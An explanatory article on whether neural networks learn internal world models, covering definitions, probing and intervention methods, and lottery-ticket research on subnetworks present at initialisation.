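# Do trained neural networks develop internal world models?

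## What would it mean for a network to contain a world model?

A world model is information inside a neural network about the state of the environment its data come from, how that state changes, or both. The idea is older than artificial intelligence. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and use it to try out alternatives before acting, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. In the late 1960s, programmers wrote such models by hand for toy worlds of blocks on a table, but the approach did not scale to messier environments.

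Researchers now disagree about whether a chatbot, or a network trained to continue lists of chess moves, learns a model of the environment that nobody built into it. They also disagree about whether such a model, if it exists, is located in an identifiable part of the network.

### Weights, activations and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Large networks have billions of them. The calculation runs in layers. The simplest kind of layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, which become the next layer's input. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input. An input's representation at a given layer is the pattern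 of activations it produces there.

Much of the evidence on world models comes from transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots. A transformer keeps a vector for each position in its input, and every layer adds its output to that vector instead of replacing it. The running sum is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes it as a shared channel from which later layers read what earlier layers wrote. The residual stream is therefore a natural place to look for information about the world.

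Training usually starts from random weights. The designer picks a loss, a number that measures how far the output is from the desired output. An algorithm called gradient descent works out, for every weight, whether a small increase or decrease would lower the loss, moves all the weights a little in the helpful direction, and repeats this over many batches of examples. In next-token prediction, the basic training task of language models, the input is a stretch of text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and the output is a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next.

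The same training method works on any sequence. A network can train on lists of chess moves, predicting each move from the earlier ones, without a board appearing in its input. The position of the pieces is then a latent state, meaning a set of facts that generate the data but that the network does not receive directly. The loss doesn't refer to the board either. Gradient descent improves the network's predictions of the next move, and there may be several quite different ways to make those predictions.

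### Three claims under one name

Researchers use the phrase "world model" for different things. The blog post *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?* reports that panelists at a 2025 workshop on the subject gave substantially different definitions. In reinforcement learning (training by reward), a world model is usually a module that engineers build to predict future states. Developers of video generators apply the phrase to the whole system. Researchers who study language models use it for something internal that nobody designed. This last sense is the disputed one, because engineers already know that a module they built is there.

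Even in that sense, the phrase covers three separate claims.

In the weakest sense, a network contains a world model if the latent state is readable from its activations. For example, the state is readable in the chess network if some simple calculation on its activations after twenty moves recovers which piece stands on which square.

A further claim is that the network encodes the dynamics, the rules by which the state changes. These rules give the probability of each next state, given the current state and an action. If the dynamics are deterministic, they reduce to a function, which *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) writes as S(t+1) = f(S(t), A(t)), where S is the state and A is the action. A network can have a readable state without encoding the dynamics. For example, the chess network might rebuild the board from the complete move list at every step and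 contain nothing that computes the next board from the current board and a move.

A further claim is that the network uses the state or the dynamics to produce its output. A network could compute an accurate representation of the board without using it, in which case the representation would not explain the moves that the network predicts.

Researchers differ on how much of this they require. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, require representations that track objects, their states and the rules governing how states change. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require only a representation of the state and leave actions to future work. Researchers who agree on what a network represents can therefore disagree on whether it contains a world model.

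### Lookup tables and heuristics

Good performance alone does not show that a network contains a world model, because it has other possible explanations. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts every board in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a stored table of move sequences. They see no point in calling it a model of the game. Nine squares can fill up in 9! = 362,880 different orders, but a board on which each square is blank, a cross or a nought has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 configurations, so many move orders lead to the same position. A network that represents the board treats these orders alike from then on, whereas the table lists them in separate rows with nothing to connect them.

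A complete table for chess is far too large to store, so the main alternative to a world model there is a set of heuristics rather than pure memorisation. A heuristic is a rule that gives the right output in a limited range of cases without representing the whole state, such as "after a capture, expect a recapture on the same square". A network might combine thousands of these and predict ordinary games very well. Quanta Magazine describes today's generative systems as "bags of heuristics" that do not cohere and may even contradict one another. That description is too confident as a general claim, partly because Li and colleagues think it possible that many networks mix a world model with miscellaneous heuristics, in which case the world model explains only part of the behaviour.

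The difference matters in practice when inputs are unusual. A rule about recaptures applies only to positions that contain its pattern, while a representation of the board works for any legal sequence of moves. A test set drawn from ordinary games may contain few unusual sequences, which is one reason to examine the inside of the network as well as its score.

### A definition, and the cases it has to exclude

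Li and colleagues turn the idea of readable state into a formal condition. Let W be the world and α the process of observation that turns it into input data X. The network is a function f from X to outputs Y. Cut it at some layer, so that f₁ is the calculation before the cut, f₂ the calculation after it, and Z the space of activations in between. Then Z contains a world model M if there are two functions, φ from the world to M and g from the activations to M, such that

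φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The right-hand side applies α first, then f₁, then g. There are two routes from the world to M, and they must agree. One simplifies the world directly. The other observes the world, runs the first part of the network on the observation, and reads M off the activations. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner, where W is the living room, α is the camera, f drives the motors, and M is the robot's place on a floor plan. If a simple function of the activations gives the robot's true place on the plan, the network contains a model of the room in this sense. Real networks are never exact, so in practice close agreement is enough.

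As stated, the condition is trivial, because one could choose any function g and define φ as the result. The researcher must therefore choose both functions from classes of simple functions fixed beforehand. The class for g is usually the linear functions. When the world has no mathematical description, φ must be something a person can readily understand and label.

That still admits trivial cases, which the remaining conditions exclude. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function computes M directly from the input. This is harder to satisfy than it looks, because the input may already contain the model in a simple form. Counts of which words occur near each other, for example, contain a rough linear model of relations such as country and capital. A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens gives a more striking example. If a system has n hidden dimensions and an instrument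 records one number from it at each step, then under mild conditions a window of 2n + 1 successive readings contains a smooth and reversible image of the full hidden state. Someone who found that image inside a trained network might wrongly conclude that the network had learned it, rather than received it in the input.

A world model is *emergent* if no function can recover it from the network's output as simply as one can from the network's internal activations. Finding a representation of sentiment inside a network trained to classify sentiment shows little, because the task almost requires the network to have one.

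The most important condition is that the model be *causal*. In the strict version, M determines the network's whole output, which Li and colleagues expect only in small synthetic tasks such as addition on a clock face. In the looser version, M determines some aspect of the output. They cite a 2017 experiment by Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever on a network that predicted the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the review was favourable. When the experimenters held it at zero during generation, the network produced negative text, and when they held it at one, positive text. The neuron affects the tone but does not determine the next character, so it is far from a complete model. Finally, a world model may be *local*, valid for only some states of the world. Li and colleagues suspect that this is the most anyone will find in general-purpose systems.

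By this definition, a single neuron that tracks mood is a world model, though many people mean considerably more by the term. *What is the "Correct" Definition of World Modeling?* gives a stricter definition. It treats the data as an invertible function of a set of latent variables and requires the representation to recover all of them, up to a simple transformation. The looser definition has the advantage that experimenters can test it one property at a time.

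### What a probe can establish

The usual test for readable state is a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. The experimenter runs the network on inputs for which the property is known and records the activations h at one layer. A linear probe predicts the property as softmax(Wh + b), where softmax turns scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to reduce errors on labelled examples, but leaves the network's weights unchanged. The probe's score is its accuracy on examples not used in training.

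A probe's accuracy means little without something to compare it with. For chess, one could train a probe for each square to predict which piece, if any, stands there. A probe that always predicted "empty" would be right for at least half the squares, because there are at most 32 pieces on the 64 squares. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the comparisons researchers use to put scores in context, and this kind of majority guess is the most basic.

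Two harder problems remain. The probe may have learned the task by itself, using the activations only as a scrambled copy of the input. Or the property may have been easy to read from the input before the network processed it. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addressed the first problem by comparing a real task with a control task. The real task was to label each word in English text with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. The network could not have learned these labels, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

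On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. This second probe could memorise nearly any labelling, so its high score on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Cutting the probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed its accuracy (97.2%) and raised its selectivity to 16.6.

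The standard check for the second problem is to run the same probe on an untrained network. Hewitt and Liang did this by feeding ELMo's context-independent word vectors through layers with random weights.

| Activations from | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Probe with hidden layer: accuracy | Probe with hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
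| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

Random layers scramble their input but preserve the information in it, and a word's identity is usually enough to predict its part of speech, which explains the 96.3% accuracy. ELMo's second layer scores about the same as the random layers on accuracy, but its selectivity is more than ten points higher with a linear probe. Hewitt and Liang interpret this to mean that word identity is harder to extract from the second layer, so a probe that does well there has to rely on something that training produced.

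Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues criticise control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They object that a task in which "love" must always be a noun or always a verb does not look like language, and that the best solution to it is a probe that only memorises. They also recommend using the most powerful probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. That is reasonable if the question is only whether the information is present. But to test for a world model of chess, we need to know whether the network has already worked out the board. A powerful enough probe could work it out from the list of moves, which also contains all the information about the board. Barez and colleagues therefore advise using simple probes by default, and cite a 2025 result that a complex enough mapping can match even a randomly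 initialised network to a causal model of the researcher's choosing.

Control tasks rely on words that recur, and Belinkov remarks that it is unclear how to build them for properties of a whole sentence. The same problem applies to board positions. Comparison with an untrained network, however, works for games without changes.

### Changing the activations

A probe score, however well controlled, can't show that the network uses the information the probe decodes. Experimenters train the probe after the network is finished, so it can decode information that has no effect on the network's output. Researchers can test whether the network uses the information with a causal intervention, changing an internal activation or weight to see whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

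One method is erasure. If a linear probe reads a yes-or-no property along a direction w, the experimenter replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w,

which removes the component along w and leaves the rest alone, and then measures how much worse the network performs. Another is patching: run the network on an input that has the property, copy the relevant part of the activations, and insert it while the network processes an input that lacks the property. If the output shifts accordingly, the inserted part carries information that the network uses.

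Networks do not always use the information that probes can read from them, and they sometimes use information that probes read poorly. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examined networks for Sudoku, mazes and the visual puzzles of the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Linear probes could read many task variables from the activations, but erasing the directions the probes found did about as little harm as erasing random ones. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the image patches that contained objects, but altering those patches had little effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes could read the count only weakly from the same patches, yet altering them could change the answer.

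If erasing a representation has no effect, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues caution. If performance drops, the erasure may have damaged something other than its target. A more demanding test is to replace one state with another and check for a specific change that mere damage is unlikely to produce. In the chess network, one would edit the activations to represent a bishop on a different square, then check whether the predicted moves become legal for the edited board.

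Showing that a network models dynamics takes still more evidence, because an edit could change the output one step later even if the network has no rule for how states unfold. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a suitable standard for networks that generate a sequence of future states on their own. A single edit must produce the whole intended later trajectory, and the result must differ from what follows no edit, a random edit, or an edit towards the wrong target.

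### Would a world model amount to understanding?

Much of the interest in world models comes from the thought that a network with one understands its subject. Gupta and Pruthi deny that this follows. Their clearest case is a thought experiment by Douglas Hofstadter, in which a vast arrangement of dominoes works as a computer that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one particular domino never falls. A model that tracks every domino can show that no neighbouring domino fell, but not that 641 is prime, which is the better explanation. They also argue that one can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order, and picture the electron orbits of Niels Bohr's atom without knowing which puzzle about light Bohr was trying to solve.

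The obvious reply is to count primality as part of the state. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if a state can include anything, no failure could count against the framework. This is a reasonable objection to loose talk of world models, but it is weaker against Li and colleagues' definition. Under that definition, the claim that a network represents primality could be refuted if a linear probe did not find it or if changing it had no effect. Gupta and Pruthi's objection concerns how strong a sign of understanding a world model would be. They do not deny that networks can have world models or claim that machines cannot understand.

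### Three reasons to expect one

Why should training produce such a thing, when the loss never asks for it? The literature offers three main arguments.

A large network contains a huge number of subnetworks, where a subnetwork is a subset of the weights with all others set to zero. The argument from selection is that training strengthens the useful subnetworks, and a subnetwork that models the environment is useful. This assumes that such a subnetwork is present at or near the start of training, and that gradient descent favours it over an equally accurate collection of heuristics.

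According to the argument from compression, a model that predicts data well can also be used to describe them briefly, and the shortest description of rich data includes a description of the process that generated them. This assumes that training tends to find functions with short descriptions among those that fit the data (a simplicity bias), and that no simpler shortcut predicts the data equally well.

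According to the argument from task diversity, a network that must solve many tasks in one environment does better by inferring the latent state once and reusing it than by learning a separate shortcut for each task. The argument holds only if the tasks depend on the same latent state and training favours the solution with the lowest total complexity.

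## Does training pick out subnetworks that were present from the start?

The argument from selection starts from the fact that a network with n weights has 2ⁿ subnetworks, since one can keep or delete each weight independently. Ten weights give 1,024 subnetworks, and 300 weights give more than there are atoms in the observable universe. With so many candidates, a few might by luck start out close to doing something useful.

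Most of the evidence on this idea comes from pruning, which means deleting weights from a network. Engineers prune trained networks so that they need less computing power to run, and can often delete 90% of the weights with little loss of accuracy. But until 2018, the smaller pruned networks seemed hard to train from scratch. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, attributed this difficulty to the starting weights.

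### Finding a winning ticket

Their hypothesis is that a randomly initialised network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can learn the task alone as well as the whole network does, provided it starts from the weights it originally had. To state this exactly, let θ₀ be the starting weights and m a mask, a list with a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to delete. The subnetwork then starts from m ⊙ θ₀, where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest loss on held-out data at training step j, with test accuracy a, and the subnetwork does so at step j′, with accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that some mask exists with

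j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a, and far fewer 1s than there are weights.

Frankle and Carbin call such a subnetwork a winning ticket, because its connections happened to draw starting values from which training works well. They search for one by iterative magnitude pruning:

1. Give the network random weights θ₀ and save a copy.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
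4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values in θ₀.
5. Return to step 2 with the smaller network.

Each round of pruning keeps 80% of the remaining weights, so n rounds keep 0.8ⁿ of the original network, or about 10.7% after ten rounds. The search takes a lot of compute because ten rounds require ten full training runs. The mask depends on all of those runs, so although a winning ticket's starting values are random, which ones are kept depends heavily on the training data.

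Frankle and Carbin first tried this on LeNet, a small network with 266,000 weights, which they trained to recognise handwritten digits. With 21.1% of its weights left, the subnetwork reached its lowest held-out loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% left, its test accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's, and it did not fall back to the full network's level until about 3.6% were left. In three larger networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the winning tickets learned up to 3.5 times faster than the full networks and were 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate.

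A control experiment showed that the starting values mattered. Frankle and Carbin kept each ticket's mask but drew new random starting weights. The accuracy of the reinitialised LeNet subnetworks fell below the full network's once only 21.1% of the weights remained, whereas the accuracy of tickets with their original values didn't fall below it until only 2.9% remained.

During training, the weights in winning tickets moved further than the other weights did, so the tickets' initial advantage isn't that their weights started near their final values.

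### Why larger networks needed a head start

On two deeper networks that are standard designs for image recognition, VGG-19 and a 20-layer residual network, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets at the usual learning rate (the size of each training step). To find them, they had to lower the rate or raise it gradually at the beginning of training.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) found a better remedy. In step 4, they rewound the surviving weights to their values from early in training rather than to their values at initialisation. They also offered a partial explanation of why this helps.

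Training involves chance even after the initial weights are fixed, because the examples arrive in random order. Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network on differently ordered data, then measured the error when they mixed the two sets of final weights as αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for α between 0 and 1. They called the network stable if the error rose by less than two percentage points along this line, which means both copies ended up in the same valley of the loss. A larger rise means the order of the data determined which valley each copy reached. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) still uses this test to analyse tickets.

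| Network and images | Accuracy lost by the subnetwork when trained from its initial weights | Point in training after which the subnetwork is stable | Point after which the full network is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 0.1 points | start | start |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3.2 points | 0.8% | 3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 2.8 points | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.4 points | 5.5% | 20% |
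| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 2.4 points | 3.5% | 16% |

In every case, the heavily pruned subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only when they were stable. LeNet's subnetworks were stable from the start. The others, including those from two networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, became stable early in training, and rewinding to about that point restored full accuracy. Frankle and colleagues use "winning ticket" only for subnetworks that start from initialisation and call the rewound ones "matching", but researchers now commonly use "ticket" for both.

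This weakens the claim that the useful subnetwork was there at the start. Step 500 is also later in training than "early" may suggest. ResNet-20 trains on batches of 128 images, so by then it has processed 64,000 images, more than the 50,000 in the whole CIFAR-10 training set. The subnetwork's weights have therefore already learned something from the data by the time it can succeed alone.

### Do the inherited weights matter at all?

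In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) examined leading methods of structured pruning, which removes whole units rather than single weights. They found that a pruned network did no better after further training than a network of the same shape trained from new random weights. They argued that pruning is useful for finding a good architecture and that the particular weights that survive contribute little. They also tested winning tickets and reported that, at the best learning rate, the original starting values gave no advantage over new random ones.

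Frankle and Carbin replied that whether the starting values matter depends on how much of the network is pruned. Their own experiments confirmed that they could remove up to 80% of VGG-19's weights, give the rest new random starting values, and still match the full network. Beyond that point, the starting values began to matter, and tickets with as little as 1.5% of the weights were much less accurate when given new ones.

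Later experiments with rewinding partly support both sides. At standard learning rates, Frankle and colleagues found that subnetworks of the larger networks did no better when trained from their initial weights than from new random ones, as Liu and colleagues had reported. But when they rewound the weights to their values from early in training, the subnetworks matched the full network, while copies with the same mask but new random weights did not. The inherited weights do help in large, heavily pruned networks, though much of the benefit seems to come from the first steps of training rather than from the random initialisation.

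### The conjecture that nobody had tested

These experiments all train subnetworks alone, but the argument from selection depends on a claim about what happens when the whole network trains. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that gradient descent finds and trains a well-initialised subnetwork inside the full network, and they said they had not tested this. On this view, large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidate subnetworks.

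The conjecture doesn't follow from the hypothesis. A subnetwork may be able to learn digits alone without being the part that learns them in the full network. Its weights may take quite different values in the two cases, since in the full network they adjust to the other weights. Many different subnetworks might also be able to learn the digits, with the pruning procedure simply returning one of them. A useful test would be to find tickets by two unrelated methods, only one of which trains the full network first. If both methods kept returning nearly the same subnetwork, that would be good evidence that training singles it out.

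### Good subnetworks without training the weights

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) proposed that a large enough random network already contains a subnetwork that performs well without any change to its weights, which is a stronger claim than the original hypothesis. The paper also introduced an algorithm to find such subnetworks. The algorithm gives every weight a score and uses only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Gradient descent adjusts the scores while the weights stay fixed. If an unused connection would have pushed the next neuron in the direction that lowers the loss, its score rises, and the connection eventually returns to the subnetwork.

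On ImageNet, a subnetwork of an untrained Wide ResNet-50 classified 73.3% of the images correctly, the same as a fully trained ResNet-34. The two were similar in size, with 20.6 million and 21.8 million weights. Training all 69 million weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gave 78.1%, so choosing weights did not fully replace adjusting them. The subnetwork's accuracy was 73.3% when the initial weights in each layer all had the same size and differed only in sign, but 67.95% when they came from the usual normal distribution.

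Similar subnetworks exist in transformers. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) describes applying several masks to a single random weight matrix, with each mask producing a different layer of a translation system. The system scored 29.45 on one standard test using BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With word vectors from a trained model, it scored 34.14, which is 98% of the score of a small trained transformer. The higher score is weaker evidence for the strong claim because the word vectors were trained.

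*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) then proved a version of the strong claim. For any target network whose weights are not too large, a random network that is twice as deep and sufficiently wide will, with high probability, contain a subnetwork that approximates the target. The subnetwork's output is within a chosen error ε of the target's on every allowed input, and it needs only a constant multiple of the target's number of weights. The width required of the random network grows polynomially with the size of the target and with 1/ε, and later proofs reduced the extra width to a logarithmic factor.

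A single weight illustrates the main idea of the proof. Suppose the target multiplies an input x by 0.5. In the random network, x can reach the output through a hidden neuron with a random incoming weight W and a random outgoing weight u. The neuron turns negative numbers into zero, so the path contributes u · max(0, Wx). If W = 0.63 and u = 0.8, this is about 0.504x for positive x and zero for negative x. A path with W = −0.71 and u = −0.7 gives about 0.497x for negative x and zero for positive x. Keeping only these two paths gives an output close to 0.5x for every x. A random pair of weights is good enough with probability of order ε/d, where d is the number of inputs, so a layer with many more than d/ε neurons very probably contains a suitable pair for every weight. The random network must be twice as deep as the target because it uses two layers to approximate each target layer.

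Malach and colleagues also showed that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can always find the best subnetwork. Such an algorithm could also train small networks, which is computationally hard in general. This is a worst-case result, so an algorithm could still succeed on ordinary problems, as ordinary training does despite the same difficulty. But the proof that a good subnetwork exists gives no reason to think that gradient descent on the weights would find it.

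### Wentworth's objection and the tangent space

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth finds it implausible that a network contains ready-made circuits at initialisation. For training to pick out a dog detector, he argues, something in the untrained network must already respond to dogs, such as a neuron that is more active when a dog is in the picture. Gradient descent could then strengthen it. An edge detector is simple enough to appear by chance, but a network can't contain a neuron for most complicated functions because there are far too many of them. Ten yes-or-no inputs already allow 2¹⁰²⁴ different yes-or-no functions, a number with 309 digits.

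The subnetworks that Ramanujan and colleagues found don't resolve this objection. They recognise objects only after every other connection is deleted. Before that, the same neurons also receive input from the rest of the random network, and their activity may have nothing to do with dogs. Ramanujan and colleagues observed that accuracy falls towards chance as the share of weights kept approaches 100%. Pruning is therefore itself a form of optimisation, and it changes what the remaining neurons compute.

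One could relax Wentworth's demand for a single neuron. A weighted combination of neurons that responds to dogs would also give gradient descent something to strengthen. Wentworth goes further in this direction and looks for the tickets in what he calls the parameter tangent space. Let f(x, θ) be the network's output for input x and weights θ. If training changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, then

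f(x, θ₀ + Δθ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + Δθ · ∂f/∂θ(x, θ₀).

The derivative on the right measures how the output for x responds to a slight change in each weight. For example, the tiny network f(x) = abx with a = 2 and b = 3 outputs 6x. Raising a by 0.1 adds 0.3x and raising b by 0.1 adds 0.2x, so the formula predicts 6.5x when both change. The true output is 2.1 × 3.1 × x = 6.51x. The parameter tangent space is the set of all functions that the right-hand side can produce as Δθ varies.

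In Wentworth's proposal, a ticket is a way of changing the weights rather than a subset of them. A network has a dog detector available at the start if some combination of its responses to small weight changes distinguishes dogs from other things, even if no neuron does so yet. The proposal is compatible with the original hypothesis about subnetworks trained alone, but it replaces the conjecture about what gradient descent does in the full network.

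The proposal holds only if the weights change so little in training that the approximation remains good. This is a reasonable description of extremely wide networks, but the stability experiments are evidence against it for several ordinary ones. If the output were linear in the weights, mixing the weights of two trained networks could not produce a higher loss than the worse of the two, because the standard losses are convex. Frankle and colleagues found that, for every network except LeNet, mixing two copies trained from the same initialisation raised the error to the level of random guessing. Those networks must have left the region where the approximation at θ₀ holds. When the copies were made slightly later in training, mixing them no longer raised the error in this way, so a tangent space taken at that point might describe the rest of training better. If so, the tickets would again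 date from early training rather than from initialisation.

Wentworth's criticism of the conjecture holds even if his proposed alternative is wrong. A subnetwork that performs well only after the rest of the network is removed does not explain what gradient descent does to the whole network.

### What pruned agents stop observing

For world models, it is more useful to ask what a ticket contains. In *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler (2021) pruned the networks of agents that learn from reward. One agent collected coins in a maze while avoiding poison and two patrolling enemies. Others balanced a pole on a cart, swung up a jointed arm or played simplified Atari games.

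Vischer and colleagues separated the effect of the mask from that of the starting weights by keeping each mask but shuffling the surviving initial weights within each layer. This did little harm to most agents with fully connected layers. Shuffling the mask as well did more harm, so most of the benefit came from which connections survived. The starting weights contributed more in some of the harder games, when the agents used convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image.

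The masks were also interpretable, because pruning often removed every connection from an input that the task didn't need. In a comparison network for handwritten digits, pruning first disconnected the pixels around the edge, which are nearly always blank. In the maze agent, the only enemy-position inputs that stayed connected were those for cells an enemy could reach, so the enemy's possible positions could be read from the pattern of connections.

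However, it falls well short of a model of the maze. The enemy's current position is given in the input, so the agent doesn't have to infer it, and we can't tell from the mask alone whether the agent predicts where the enemy will go next. Pruning also makes a complete model less likely, because it removes whatever the reward does not depend on, including parts of the environment that would matter for a different task.

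Vischer and colleagues also tested the claim that larger networks do better because they contain more potential tickets. On their tasks, larger networks did not produce better tickets for a given number of remaining weights, and smaller networks could work with fewer weights in total. They suspect that common ways of setting the initial weights make magnitude pruning remove too much from some layers. The result is therefore evidence against that claim, but not against the broader idea that training selects subnetworks that were already present.

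### What a ticket preserves

What a surviving subnetwork computes is hard to determine in most networks. In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) avoided this problem by using networks small enough that the solution could be read off the weights. The task was to decide whether, among several groups of four yes-or-no inputs, at least one group was entirely "yes". Training tends to build neurons with four positive effective weights for a group, which together measure whether all four inputs are "yes". Neurons that count against a "yes" answer tend to have one positive weight and three negative ones. Bebchuk and Shavit could therefore measure how close each part of the untrained network was to one of these patterns by counting the weights with the wrong sign.

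In one experiment, researchers trained networks with 32 hidden neurons, kept the more important half of the first layer's weights, reset them to their starting values and trained again. These subnetworks, called "tickets", reached an average accuracy of 76.7%, close to the full network's 77.1%, while a random half of the weights reached 73.6%. At the start, about 37% of all locations in both the tickets and the random selection were within one wrong sign of a complete pattern. Among the locations that later held complete patterns, however, the share was 69.3% in the tickets and 54.6% in the random selection.

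In this toy setting, the conjecture is partly true. Training the full network completed many of the patterns that started out close to complete, but it dropped others, especially on neurons already crowded with patterns for other groups. The surviving patterns also don't form a fixed subnetwork. When Bebchuk and Shavit retrained a ticket, a pattern often reappeared on a different neuron, and only about 53% of the full network's patterns came back in the same place.

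The experiments also support Wentworth's point about pruning. In one run, deleting three quarters of the first layer's weights and keeping the rest at their initial values gave 85.6% accuracy before any retraining, because the deletions themselves had created many of the right patterns. Bebchuk and Shavit therefore reject the idea of "a finished sparse circuit already sitting in the initial weights". They acknowledge the small scale of their result, comparing it to a cancer cure that works in mice.

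### Why selection does not yet favour a world model

The patterns in Bebchuk and Shavit's networks match the rule that generated the data, but the network's only task was to compute that rule, so any accurate solution had to represent it in some way. In contrast, a network that predicts chess moves might do about as well on ordinary games by using heuristics as by tracking the board.

The theorem of Malach and colleagues implies that if a network of moderate size can track the board, a wide enough random network contains a subnetwork that does nearly the same. It also contains subnetworks that apply the heuristics and others that predict absurd moves. The existence of a board-tracking subnetwork therefore gives no reason to expect training to favour it over an equally accurate set of heuristics. Nobody has shown that board-tracking subnetworks are more common than heuristic ones or easier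 for gradient descent to reach.

The experiments give good reason to expect that a trained network contains sparse structure suited to its task, and that this structure forms early in training. In the agents that Vischer and colleagues studied, it even left out parts of the surroundings that were irrelevant to reward. The structure will be a model of the environment only if something else, such as a simplicity bias or a range of tasks too broad for a small set of heuristics, favours such a model over the alternatives.

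## Can knowledge about the environment be traced to a subnetwork?

A chess network could store the rules for updating the board in its weights. The weights don't change during a game, so the bishop's current square could appear only in the activations. Researchers who look for a subnetwork are looking for what the weights store, which might be general facts about the environment, its dynamics, or the procedure for working out the current state from the input.

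Researchers isolate a single function by training a mask for it while leaving the network's weights unchanged. Pruning a network for its whole task, as in the search for winning tickets, does not separate knowledge about the environment from the network's other functions.

### Learning a mask for one function

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) proposed probing a network by deleting weights rather than adding many new ones, which reduces the risk that the probe learns the task by itself. If the remaining weights of a trained language model can label parts of speech without being changed, the model probably already contained most of what the task requires.

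Gradient descent needs quantities that it can change gradually, whereas a mask entry is either 0 or 1. Cao and colleagues therefore give each weight φᵢ an adjustable number θᵢ that controls the chance of keeping it. At every training step they draw a random number Uᵢ between 0 and 1 and compute

Sᵢ = σ((log(Uᵢ / (1 − Uᵢ)) + θᵢ) / β)

Zᵢ = min(1, max(0, 1.2Sᵢ − 0.1)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. The network then runs with φᵢZᵢ in place of φᵢ. The second line makes exact zeros and ones possible, since Zᵢ is 0 whenever Sᵢ is below 1/12 and 1 whenever Sᵢ is above 11/12. The loss combines the error on the task with a penalty on the expected share of non-zero entries, so θᵢ falls for weights that the task does not need. One mask entry can also control a whole neuron or a whole weight matrix.

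Cao and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model from 2018, with three tasks: identifying parts of speech, grammatical dependencies between words, and the names of people, places and organisations. They compared the method with a conventional probe with one hidden layer, and also ran both on copies of BERT with random weights.

| Task | Probe | Trained BERT | Random layers, trained word vectors | All weights random |
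|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Subnetwork | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parts of speech | Hidden layer | 90.3 | 86.5 | 69.2 |
| Dependencies | Subnetwork | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Dependencies | Hidden layer | 76.7 | 54.1 | 42.8 |
| Names | Subnetwork | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |
| Names | Hidden layer | 84.8 | 69.4 | 53.3 |

On dependencies, training BERT's layers raised the subnetwork's score by 32.6 points and the conventional probe's by 22.6, so the subnetwork is the better detector of what training added. BERT's layers contain 72 blocks of weights of equal size. A mask that only keeps or deletes whole blocks takes just 72 bits to specify, and it still did well on parts of speech and dependencies, whereas the conventional probe deteriorated sharply at around 20,000 bits. Neither count includes the final classifier, which both methods train.

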